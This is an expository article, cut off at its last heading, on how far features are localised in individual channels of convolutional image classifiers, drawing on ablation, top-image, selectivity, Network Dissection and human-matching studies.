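# How localised features are in the channels of convolutional neural networks: evidence from ablation and top-image ranking

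## What does it mean for a feature to be localised in a channel?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that passes an image through a series of layers to reach a decision, such as "dog" or "bicycle". Training on labelled photographs sets the network's weights, often millions of them, and the result can work well without anyone knowing what each part does. To find out, researchers often study a layer one channel at a time, where a channel is one of the layer's parallel outputs. They collect the images that activate the channel most strongly and look for what those images share. If nearly all of them show dogs' ears, the researchers label the channel a dog's-ear detector.

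The practice is about as old as the modern networks. Zeiler and Fergus looked inside AlexNet, an early image classifier, in 2014 and found edges in the first layers and more complex patterns deeper down, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. But the label "dog's-ear detector" carries an assumption, namely that the feature is localised in the channel. A feature here is a property of the input, such as an edge, a texture or an ear, that the network represents. It is localised if one channel carries it, or very few do. (Where the ear sits in the photograph has nothing to do with it.)

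### From filter to top images

Each channel comes from one filter, a small block of weights. The network places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each value in the patch by the matching weight and adds up the products. Consider a 3×3 filter with +1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right. It gives 3 for a patch with a bright left column (1) and darkness elsewhere (0). It gives 0 for an evenly bright patch and −3 for a patch where only the right column is bright. Most networks then replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU, so this filter detects edges whose bright side is on the left.

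The network applies the same filter at every position, and the resulting grid of values is the channel's activation map for that image. Filters in deeper layers work the same way, but their input is all the maps from the previous layer, so they can combine edges into curves, and curves and fur into something like an ear. The maps usually get smaller in deeper layers. In the last convolutional layers that Fong and Vedaldi (2018) examined in *Net2Vec*, the maps are 14 by 14 in the classifier VGG16 and 7 by 7 in GoogLeNet.

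Even a 14-by-14 map has 196 values, and images cannot be put in order by 196 numbers at once. Researchers therefore reduce the map to a single number, the channel score. Common choices are the mean of the values, the maximum, and the squared norm, which is the sum of the squared values. They can disagree badly, as three invented images with maps of only four positions show:

| Image | Activation map | Mean | Maximum | Squared norm |
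|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sharp ear, small in the frame | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | **10** | 100 |
| A shaggy coat that fills the frame | 5, 5, 5, 5 | **5** | 5 | 100 |
| Two fairly clear ears | 8, 8, 0, 0 | 4 | 8 | **128** |

Each score ranks a different image first, and the mean and the maximum rank the three images in opposite orders. The maximum doesn't depend on how much of the image excites the channel. The mean dilutes a strong response in a small area, since one strongly active position on a 14-by-14 map adds only 1/196 of its value to the mean. Someone who looked only at the image with the highest mean would label this channel "fur". The squared norm equals the number of positions times the sum of the squared mean and the variance, so both a high average and an uneven map increase it.

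So practice varies. Fong and Vedaldi average over positions when they use channels to tell whether an image contains something. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, sum over positions, which gives the same order as the mean when all maps have the same size. The mean has a good argument for it in the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, which Hesse and colleagues studied, because the network itself averages each map before classifying, but elsewhere the choice is mostly convention.

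To find a channel's top images, the researcher runs every image in a dataset through the network, orders the images by channel score and keeps the first *k*. Fong and Vedaldi used a collection of more than 60,000 images, so the top nine make up only 0.015 per cent of it. They object to judging a channel by so small a share, because the top images favour cases that are easy to interpret and may not represent how the channel behaves on average.

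Top images also don't establish what in the picture the channel responds to. Photographs of dogs' ears also show dogs' heads, usually with grass or a sofa in the background, and the channel could be responding to any of these. *Feature Visualization* (2017) recommends a second method, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the channel responds strongly. Whatever appears in such an image is there because it raised the response. But this method tends to produce one extreme example and can miss other things the channel responds to, which a search through real photographs would find.

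### Three claims in one word

Suppose every top image for channel 12 of some network contains a dog's ear. "The dog's ear is localised in channel 12" could still mean that the channel responds to nothing else (exclusive localisation), that no other channel in the layer carries the feature (complete localisation), or that the network's output depends on the channel (causal localisation).

Fong and Vedaldi drew part of this distinction when they asked whether a single filter encodes a concept "fully" and "exclusively". Their "fully" is a little weaker than "complete" here. It means that the filter can encode the concept without other filters, but another filter may encode it equally well.

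Testing the causal claim that a channel affects the network's output requires an intervention, usually ablation. Researchers run the network on a set of images, then run it again on the same images with the channel's output replaced by a fixed value, often zero, and compare the results. Optimising an image from noise to activate the channel tests only how the channel responds to the image. A channel can respond strongly to such an image even if no later layer uses its output.

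None of the three claims implies the others. For example, channel 12 might respond only to dogs' ears, while channels 40 and 77 respond to ears among other things. If all the later weights on channel 12 are close to zero, the network gets its information about ears from channels 40 and 77. Ablating channel 12 would then have almost no effect, so the ear feature is localised only in the exclusive sense.

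Now suppose channel 12 is the only channel that responds to ears, but it also responds to folded napkins. Suppose also that the network recognises dogs by muzzle and fur, and that ears play no part in its answers. Then the complete claim holds, but the other two fail.

The causal claim can hold without the others. Suppose that channels 12, 40 and 77 all respond to both ears and napkins. The next layer adds up their outputs, with a heavy weight on channel 12, and without that channel the total is too low to produce the answer "dog". Ablating channel 12 does real damage, even though it is not the only channel that responds to ears and it also responds to napkins. Barez and colleagues warn of the same gap in language models, where a researcher may find a direction in the model's activations that switches refusals on and off while other structures that also carry refusal remain undiscovered.

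If ablating a channel thought to detect ears lowers the network's accuracy, the loss may be in an unrelated category, such as napkins. Researchers therefore have to measure the change in accuracy for each category before treating it as evidence about ears.

### The grandmother cell

Neuroscientists had the same argument about brain cells decades earlier. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the term "grandmother cell" to a joke that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the joke, a neurosurgeon destroys all of the roughly 18,000 neurons in a patient's brain that respond only to the patient's mother, however she appears. The patient still understands what a mother is and remembers the blintzes on Thursdays, but doesn't know who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed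 much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells "gnostic" neurons.

Gross defines a grandmother cell as one that responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus. In ensemble coding, the alternative, each cell responds to wrinkles, white hair or several different old women, and only the pattern across the group identifies one grandmother. Gross adds that many cells might respond to the same grandmother, so losing one or two might do no harm. Lettvin's surgeon, for example, has to remove thousands. In the classic idea, then, a grandmother cell responds to only one grandmother but need not be the only cell that represents her.

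The idea fell out of favour and then came back, as *The Value of Failure in Science* describes, with reports of human neurons that respond to individual celebrities. One neuron, reported in 2005, fired in response to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 other pictures. The next day it also fired in response to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. The exclusive claim generally has this problem, because any experiment shows a finite set of images and an untested image may be an exception.

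Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that grandmother cells may exist and ask whether they do anything. They describe three ways such a cell could be wired. A "dead-end" cell responds to grandmother but connects to nothing that produces behaviour, like an indicator light on a machine. A "bottleneck" cell is nearly the only route from perception to behaviour, so losing it would severely impair recognition of grandmother. An "integrated" cell feeds into behaviour alongside a large population of cells that does the same work without it. They consider the integrated arrangement the most likely.

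Their main evidence comes from recordings of 219 neurons in monkeys distinguishing pictures of trees from other pictures. A classifier using these recordings identified which kind of picture the monkey had seen with 83 per cent accuracy. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one of the two categories did not significantly change the accuracy, but leaving out 49 neurons that responded to both, with a preference for one, reduced it greatly. The likely reason is that each highly selective neuron responded to only a few of the trees, so even together they did not cover the category.

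This result is striking, but it is weaker evidence about causation than Thomas and French suggest. They left the neurons out of a data analysis but did not remove them from the monkeys. The analysis shows that the information was available elsewhere in the recorded population, which counts against the complete claim, but it cannot show whether the monkeys' brains used the selective cells. In an artificial network, a researcher can test whether a channel is used by switching it off.

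### Distributed representation, polysemantic channels and superposition

Distributed representation is the technical name for the ensemble side of the dispute. *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* (2017) takes its two-part definition from Hinton and colleagues' work of 1986. Many units share the content, so a feature is not complete in one channel. Each unit also contributes to the representation of many things, so a channel is not exclusive to one feature.

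A distributed code can represent more things with the same number of channels. Three channels that are either on or off can mark three things if each channel is reserved for one, but seven if each combination of active channels marks a different thing. Fong and Vedaldi argue similarly that because a layer usually has far fewer channels than a complex scene has concepts, its code must be at least partly distributed. This assumes that the layer represents all those concepts, which is plausible for a rich scene but can't be established by counting.

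A polysemantic channel responds strongly to two or more unrelated features. The best-known example is a unit in GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1) that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Another is channel 1660 of ResNet-50, which Hesse and colleagues found responds most strongly to images of digital clocks and cauliflowers. A channel that responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right is not polysemantic, because both features are dog heads. Nor is a channel that helps to recognise twenty breeds of dog by the same snout. Barez and colleagues, writing mainly about language models, use a stricter definition, under which a unit must respond strongly to both concepts and interventions on those responses must change the model's behaviour on both. By that standard, mixed top images can only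 suggest that a channel is polysemantic.

Superposition is one proposed explanation. According to the hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions. A direction is a weighted mixture of channels. Say that a dog's ear adds 2 to channel 1 and 1 to channel 2, while a car front adds 1 to channel 1 and 2 to channel 2. Both channels are now polysemantic. But there are only two features in two channels, and a later layer can separate them exactly. If the channels hold the values *a* and *b*, then:

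ear = (2*a* − *b*)/3 and car front = (2*b* − *a*)/3

So polysemantic channels do not prove superposition. Superposition begins when the two channels also represent a third feature, such as a bicycle wheel that adds 1 to each channel. If both channels then have a value of 3, the image may contain three units of wheel, or one ear and one car front, because two values cannot determine three unknowns. But if ears and car fronts almost never appear in the same photograph, the wheel is a safe guess, and the network can represent the extra feature and make only occasional mistakes.

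Two channels leave little room for this trick, but larger layers leave much more. A layer with *n* channels has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues trained small artificial networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon. They add that it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

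However, ReLU acts on each channel separately, which makes the channels special among all possible directions and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with them. A convolutional layer may well contain both channels that respond to a single feature and channels that respond to several. Olah and colleagues report both kinds in consecutive layers of GoogLeNet. One layer has a channel that detects cars, and the next spreads the car feature over several channels that mostly respond to dogs.

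### Which measurement bears on which claim

Top images can refute the exclusive claim, as the cauliflowers do, but they provide little support for it because they leave out every image that moderately activates the channel. Confirming the claim requires the channel's responses across the whole dataset. Selectivity measures summarise these responses in one number by comparing the response to one category with the response to others. Testing the complete claim requires looking at the other channels as well, by comparing how well a simple classifier can find dogs' ears from channel 12 alone, from the whole layer, and from the whole layer without channel 12. Ablation addresses the causal claim.

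Changes in the order of the top images are harder to interpret. If someone paints the ears out of the photographs and their ranking doesn't change, the channel was probably not responding to ears, and the search for the ear feature has to move to another channel. If someone changes the network instead and keeps the photographs the same, a new ranking shows that the channel's response depended on whatever was changed. It does not show that the network has lost the ear feature, because other channels may still carry it.

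## How specific is a single channel's response?

A channel may respond to many other things even if its top 100 images all show monarch butterflies. Suppose those images come from ImageNet's training set, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, including 1,300 photographs of monarchs. A researcher lowers the activation threshold until half of the monarch photographs, 650 images, exceed it. If 6,500 photographs of other things also exceed it, only 9 per cent of the images above the threshold would show a monarch.

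The example is invented, but real units can behave much like this, and the verdict on them depends on the measure. Call a monarch above the threshold a hit and any other image above it a false alarm. The usual measures are then:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision among the top *k* images | images of the class among the top *k* ÷ *k* | 100 ÷ 100 = 100% |
| Precision at the threshold | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 650 ÷ 7,150 = 9% |
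| Hit rate | hits ÷ all images of the class | 650 ÷ 1,300 = 50% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ all other images | 6,500 ÷ 1,280,000 = 0.5% |
| Informedness | hit rate − false-alarm rate | 49.5% |

The channel's precision at the threshold is only 9 per cent, despite a tiny false-alarm rate, because other photographs outnumber monarchs by nearly a thousand to one. This is still about 90 times better than picking images at random, which would find a monarch 0.1 per cent of the time, so the channel carries a good deal of information about monarchs. But someone who guessed "monarch" whenever the channel's activation passed the threshold would be wrong about 91 per cent of the time.

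Many studies use the class selectivity index instead, which needs no threshold. It compares the mean channel score for one class with the mean for all other images:

selectivity index = (mean for the class − mean for the rest) / (mean for the class + mean for the rest)

If a channel's scores never fall below zero, the index for its preferred class runs from 0, for no preference, to 1, for a score of 0 on every image outside that class. Suppose the monarch channel scores about 10 on every image above the threshold and 0 on the others. Its mean score is 5 for monarchs and 0.05 for other images, which gives an index of 0.98, even though the channel misses half of the monarchs. Adding 5 to every score and to the threshold leaves the order of the images, the hits and the false alarms unchanged, but lowers the index to 0.33.

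The selectivity index depends heavily on how often a channel doesn't respond. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with two constructed extremes in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. A unit that responds to only one image, from a class of 100, has an index of 1. A unit that responds strongly to everything, but slightly more to one class, has an index of 0.06, even though all its top images belong to that class.

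### Monarch units in AlexNet

The monarch example was not chosen at random. Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and applied all these measures to the same units. They examined 233 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer and about 5,000 units in the two fully connected layers that follow. Their most striking examples are fully connected units, which are not channels in the sense used here because each produces one number per image and has no activation map.

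One of these units had a selectivity index of 0.92, and 59 of its top 60 images showed monarchs. Under a standard that other researchers had used since 2015, a unit is an object detector if more than 75 per cent of its top 60 images show the same object, so this unit easily qualifies. But the dataset contained 1,241 correctly classified monarchs, and those 59 were 5 per cent of them. Another 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

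Lowering the threshold catches more monarchs but also lets in far more images of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, and the best unit, again a monarch unit, reached 0.91. They give it a false-alarm rate above 99 per cent, but by the table's definition, a unit with an informedness of 0.91 has a false-alarm rate of at most 9 per cent. They evidently mean the share of images above the threshold that show something else. Even this share should be slightly lower, at most about 98 per cent, since 9 per cent of some 720,000 other images is about 65,000 false alarms, against 1,241 monarchs.

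Their point still holds after the correction, but it reflects the rarity of monarchs in the dataset as much as the unit's response. Similarly, a test for a rare disease can separate the sick from the healthy very well even though most people who test positive are healthy. If half of the photographs had shown monarchs, more than 90 per cent of the images above this unit's threshold would have shown them. Precision at a threshold therefore depends on the dataset as well as the channel, and a figure from one dataset doesn't carry over to another.

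A unit meets the strictest standard, that of a perfect grandmother cell, if every image of a class activates it more strongly than any other image does. This standard does not depend on how rare the class is. Gale and colleagues found no such unit in the hidden layers. In the unit that came closest, 8 per cent of the monarch butterfly images produced a higher activation than any image of another class.

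The highest precision of any channel in the last convolutional layer was 77 per cent, here measured among the top 100 images, and that channel had an index of only 0.55. The channel with the highest index, 0.75, had a precision of 5 per cent. On average, a channel's index was 0.49 for its top class and 0.46 for its second, a very small difference. Across all the units, the correlation between precision and the index was just 0.38, so ranking units by precision will identify different units as "selective" than ranking them by the index.

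Gale and colleagues also generated 100 images for each unit that strongly activated it, and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3 per cent of the channels. In those channels, the class with the highest selectivity index never matched what the volunteers saw. For one channel, the volunteers saw dogs, the top photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, and the class with the highest index was computer monitors. The 4.3 per cent is a low estimate of how many channels make sense to people, because volunteers had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture.

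From these results, Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. The evidence is strong for whole object classes but weaker for features in general. ImageNet's classes are the network's final outputs, and there is no particular reason for a channel in a middle layer to match one of them. A channel could respond exclusively to black veins on an orange background and still fail as a monarch detector, because other butterflies have that pattern and a monarch with folded wings may not show it. Gale and colleagues acknowledge something like this when they suggest that the monarch units respond to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes.

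### Matching a channel to regions of an image

To test whether a channel responds to black veins, a researcher needs images with labels for veins. Zhou, Bau and colleagues assembled a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, objects and scenes, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). Most of the labels mark the exact pixels, so researchers can compare where a channel responds with where the concept is.

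Their method, Network Dissection, first collects every value in a channel's activation maps over the whole dataset and sets a threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent exceed. It then enlarges each map to the size of the image and marks the area above the threshold. Finally it compares the marked area with the area that carries a given label, adding up over all relevant images:

overlap score = area that is both marked and labelled / area that is marked, labelled or both

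This score is called intersection over union, and it equals 1 when the two areas coincide. Zhou and colleagues count a channel as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest score.

A threshold of 0.04 is low. If the marked area and the buses in the dataset are equally large, the score passes 0.04 once 8 per cent of the marked area lies on buses. But high scores are often impossible, because the marked area is always around 0.5 per cent of the dataset. If a concept covers 5 per cent, a channel whose marked area lies entirely on that concept scores only 0.10. The threshold is a compromise, and Zhou and colleagues report that other values change the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them.

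With this approach, channels look much more orderly. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, people confirmed a description for 194 of the 256 channels, and 114 of the 194 were objects. (The matches also depend on the channels themselves, since rotating the layer's axes at random removes many of them.)

Gale and colleagues tested 49 channels that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in VGG16 and two versions of GoogLeNet. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. The best channel had 58 buses among the 100 photographs that activated it most. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the channel with the highest overlap score for buses had none. Nearly every bus photograph activated these channels to some degree, but so did 22 to 97 per cent of the other photographs, depending on the channel.

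The two groups use the word "detector" differently. For Zhou and colleagues, a channel detects buses if its strongest responses overlap with buses more than with any other labelled concept, and the overlap exceeds a small minimum. Gale and colleagues suggest that a bus detector should have a response threshold that most bus images exceed, with more hits than false alarms. A channel that responds to rows of large windows could easily meet the first definition in street scenes and fail the second on ImageNet, which also contains greenhouses and trains.

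The retest slightly understates how specific the channels are, because ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a bus behind a traffic light can count as a false alarm. But this seems unlikely to explain a channel with no buses at all among its top 100 images. The second definition is much more relevant to the exclusive claim, and a Network Dissection label is better read as the best match among 1,197 concepts than as a full account of what the channel responds to.

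### Can people predict what activates a channel?

Both approaches need a list of concepts, and a channel may respond to something that is not on it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, avoided this problem with a matching task in which participants do not have to name what a channel responds to. A participant sees nine images that activate a channel of GoogLeNet strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant then sees two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chooses the one that activates the channel strongly. A participant who guesses will be right 50 per cent of the time on average.

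The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 92 per cent of the time when they saw photographs as examples, 82 per cent when they saw synthetic images generated to activate the channel, and close to chance when they saw no examples. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 91 per cent with photographs and 72 per cent with synthetic images. Experts did no better than lay people. The number of examples mattered more than expertise. Accuracy fell to 73 per cent when participants saw a single strongly activating photograph and none from the other extreme.

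So the top images of a typical GoogLeNet channel have something in common that people can see and use. But a polysemantic channel can pass this test too, such as the ResNet-50 channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. If the nine examples include some of each, anyone who sees a cauliflower next to a photograph from the bottom of the ranking will choose the cauliflower. A score of 100 per cent would show that the examples cover the kinds of image at the top of the ranking, but the channel could still respond to more than one thing.

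*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, published in 2023, reports that none of the newer models tested was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Larger networks could have done better, because a network with more channels might not need to squeeze several features into one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the matching task on nine models, with at least 84 randomly chosen units from each and more than 130,000 responses in total. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets from about 1 million images to 400 million. Two were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have no convolutional channels. Accuracy with photographs was around 80 per cent for all nine models.

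In the same study, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a harder version of the task, and its results matter more for specificity. They used two of the models, ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained on captioned images. The examples still came from the extremes of the unit's activations, but the new photographs came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy.

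In a collection of 1.28 million photographs, 12,800 activate the channel at least as strongly as an image at the 99th percentile. If people who have studied the top nine images can't tell which images fall in this range, the top nine are a poor guide to most of what activates the channel.

The drop could occur because the weaker images contain other features, or because they contain the same feature in a faint or partly hidden form that people overlook. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the distribution of activations has a single smooth peak, with no separate cluster of strong responses. That suggests that the unit doesn't switch abruptly between two kinds of behaviour. But the distribution doesn't show what the images contain, which could still change gradually as activations fall, for example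 from clocks to cauliflowers.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about 25,000 dollars. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a program tuned to match human judgements of how similar two images look.

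For each of the two new photographs, the program works out the average similarity to the strongly activating examples and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result *D*. The probability of a correct choice is then

*p* = σ(α × (*D* of the strongly activating photograph − *D* of the weakly activating one))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The researchers fitted the constant α to a small sample of human answers. The score is the average of *p* over 20 such tasks.

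The score correlates closely with human performance, at 0.98 for whole models and 0.80 for single units, where noise in the human answers limits the correlation to about 0.82. The researchers also used the score to pick the 42 units in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that should be hardest for people, and the 42 that should be easiest. New participants found the units hard or easy as predicted.

The program made it possible to test more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). Wider layers scored higher, as the superposition hypothesis would suggest, though width tends to correlate with other factors such as depth.

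The researchers followed a ResNet-50 through training. Its average score was already above chance before training began, apparently because many units with random weights respond to colour. The average jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined while the network's accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that simple features, which are easy to recognise, gradually give way to more complex ones. This seems plausible, so a falling score need not mean that the channels are becoming less specific. A channel for "blue" gets a high score but is of little use for telling a shark from a swimming pool. A channel that responds very specifically to a complicated shape may get a low score because the scoring program compares whole images.

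### Similar images and predictable responses

A channel can respond to many things even if its top images all show the same kind of thing. Top images can only come from the dataset, so a channel that responds to clocks and cauliflowers will look like a clock detector if the dataset contains no cauliflowers. Top images also leave out the channel's weaker responses, which later layers receive too.

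Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to include more of a unit's range. Most of it concerns vision transformers and sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity through a new set of units, only a few of which are active for any one image. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the MonoSemanticity score, which compares every pair of images in a dataset. Another network rates how similar the two images are, and each pair has a weight equal to the product of the unit's responses to them, rescaled so that the lowest response is 0 and the highest is 1. The score is the weighted average similarity:

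score = Σ (weight × similarity) / Σ weight

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs. With that divisor, a unit that is inactive for most images could not score near 1, yet the paper reports scores of 0.9 and above for such units. In a study with 1,000 questions, people saw the top images of two units and judged which set was more coherent. Their judgements agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two units' scores were close and 94 per cent when they were far apart.

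The rescaling is a weakness, and it may explain part of the gap between the original units and the autoencoder units in the transformer that Pach and colleagues tested. The best original unit scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder units scored between 0.57 and 1. If a unit's responses run from −5 to 5, a response of zero is rescaled to 0.5, so thousands of irrelevant images get substantial weight in the average. An autoencoder unit that is exactly zero for most images avoids this problem, as would a convolutional channel after ReLU.

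*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (July 2026) scores autoencoder units without using an outside network. It describes each image by the set of units that respond to it more strongly than their own average. Two images are similar if their sets share many units and differ in few. A unit scores high if the images that activate it are similar in this sense. The measure covers every image above the unit's average, including images ranked well below the top ones, but it still starts from the images that activate the unit and measures what they have in common.

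The opposite test starts from a concept and predicts the unit's response. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of test to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. It measures coherence by how similar a unit's top 100 images are to one another. To measure predictability, it chooses the single concept that best describes each unit, has another model estimate how strongly that concept is present in images not used for the choice, and correlates these estimates with the unit's actual responses. The correlation includes weak and moderate responses as well as strong ones.

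For the original units, the average correlation was only about 0.10. Some of the shortfall must come from the test itself, because the right concept may not be on the list and the model that detects it makes mistakes. But scores on the two tests can also move in opposite directions. When Bağcı and colleagues replaced the units with a smaller set of mixtures from principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, coherence fell from 36 to 33 per cent and predictability rose from 10 to 14 per cent. Their own method, which splits each unit into several more specific ones, scored highest on both tests, but coherence still reached only 65 per cent and the average correlation only 0.34.

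## How many channels does it take to recognise one object or part?

A channel that responds only to bicycles may still miss bicycles seen from the front, and the network then needs other channels to recognise them. To measure how much of a feature one channel carries, researchers train a simple classifier on that channel's score alone, then on more channels, and compare each result with that of a classifier trained on the whole layer.

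If it takes 40 channels to nearly match the whole layer's result, no single channel carries the feature completely. Even if one channel were enough, others might carry it too.

### Twenty classes of object in AlexNet

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) carried out this experiment in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. They scored each of the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer by the maximum of its 6-by-6 activation map. They ran the network on image regions from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with boxes drawn around objects of 20 classes, using only the contents of the boxes.

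They began with single channels and used average precision, which for a class such as cats takes every cat into account, not just those in the top images. To calculate its basic form, a researcher ranks all the boxes by channel score, goes down the list, and at each cat notes the share of boxes so far that contain cats. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If the only three cats are at positions 1, 2 and 6, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the average precision is 0.83. If the third cat is at position 300 instead, the average precision drops to 0.67.

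By this measure, Agrawal and colleagues found channels resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, precision fell sharply before a channel had detected even a modest share of the objects.

They then counted the channels needed to recognise each class. For each class, they trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the 256 scores by a weight and adds up the results. They sorted the channels by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign, and trained new classifiers on the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and so on, up to all 256. The table gives the number of channels needed to reach 50 or 90 per cent of the whole layer's average precision. The last column is for a network that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on PASCAL's objects.

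| Class | 50% | 90% | 90%, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 | 25 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 | 30 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 | 50 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 | 80 |
| Median of all 20 classes | 10 | 40 | 35 |

The number of channels needed depends heavily on how good the classifier has to be. For bicycles, three channels get halfway, but reaching 90 per cent takes another 32. Most of the classes have a similar long tail of channels that each add a little.

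The counts are best read as upper limits, because Agrawal and colleagues ranked the channels once, by their weights in the full classifier, and did not search for the smallest sufficient set. When two channels carry nearly the same information, a classifier tends to divide the weight between them, so both may be counted when one would be enough. The researchers also tested no set sizes between 50 and 80 channels, so a count of 80 could mean anything from 51 to 80.

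The low count for people should also carry less weight because people are by far the most common class in PASCAL VOC. A channel that ranked the boxes at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the class's share of the boxes, so a single channel starts much closer to the halfway mark for people than for sofas.

Agrawal and colleagues also listed the 50 most important channels for each class and found little overlap between the lists, although related classes shared more. This is weak evidence that each class has its own group of channels, because the average overlap could not have been far below what chance would produce. The 20 lists have 1,000 entries in total but there are only 256 channels, so the average channel appears on about four lists. Two lists must therefore share at least 15 per cent of their channels on average, while lists drawn at random would share about 20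 per cent.

The last hidden layer was much more localised after fine-tuning. It has units rather than channels, but they can be counted in the same way. For 18 of the 20 classes, a single unit reached half of the full performance. Two units reached 90 per cent for cars and for people, while sofas needed 40. This layer feeds directly into the network's output, which fine-tuning had adjusted to these same classes, so it is not surprising that many of the layer's units correspond to them.

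### A search for the best set of channels

Parts are narrower than whole objects, so they might take fewer channels to recognise. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested 105 parts from 16 object classes in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, again using a fine-tuned AlexNet. They treated each peak in a channel's activation map as a detection. Because a peak gives only a rough location, they trained a separate program to turn it into a box around the part, and counted the box as correct if its overlap score with the true box was at least 0.4.

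They also looked for good sets of channels directly, with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 200 random sets, scores each by average precision, combines and alters the better ones to make 200 new sets, and repeats this for 100 generations. A set's detections are simply all the detections of its members. In the last convolutional layer, the averages over the 105 parts were:

| Channels used | Average precision |
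|---|---|
| Best single channel | 19.0% |
| Set found by the search (about 19 channels) | 24.2% |
| Same number of channels, chosen by individual performance | 18.8% |
| All 256 channels | 9.2% |

Combining the channels that performed best individually worked no better than using the best one alone, apparently because they often detected the same examples. The search selected channels that complemented one another, and more than half of these were not among the best individual performers. For example, one selected channel detected a small third wheel on a car that the others had missed.

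The result for all 256 channels is poor mainly because of how the method combines them. Each channel adds its own false positives, and the other channels cannot cancel them. A weighted classifier could give the irrelevant channels a weight of zero, so this result doesn't show that the whole layer contains less information than 19 of its channels.

The number of channels chosen varied widely between parts. The search chose a single channel for a person's head, with an average precision of 58 per cent. For a cow's head, it chose 34 channels, which raised average precision from 25 to 42 per cent. For the body of an aeroplane, it chose 49, which raised average precision from 29 to 46 per cent.

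However, these counts include channels that contribute nothing, because the search had no penalty for large sets. In AlexNet's second layer, the 45 channels it returned for a cow's torso did no better together than the best one alone. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also ran the search ten times for car wheels. The average precision was almost identical each time, at about 39 per cent, even though the number of channels varied around a mean of 16 with a standard deviation of 2.7.

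For most parts, the number of channels hardly matters because no set of channels recognised the part well. Only 34 of the 105 parts reached an average precision of 30 per cent, even though the researchers used images from the network's own training set and ignored everything outside the object's box. Large parts and parts that distinguish an object from others, such as wheels, did best, while the best set for a person's foot reached only 2.6 per cent.

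### Learned mixtures

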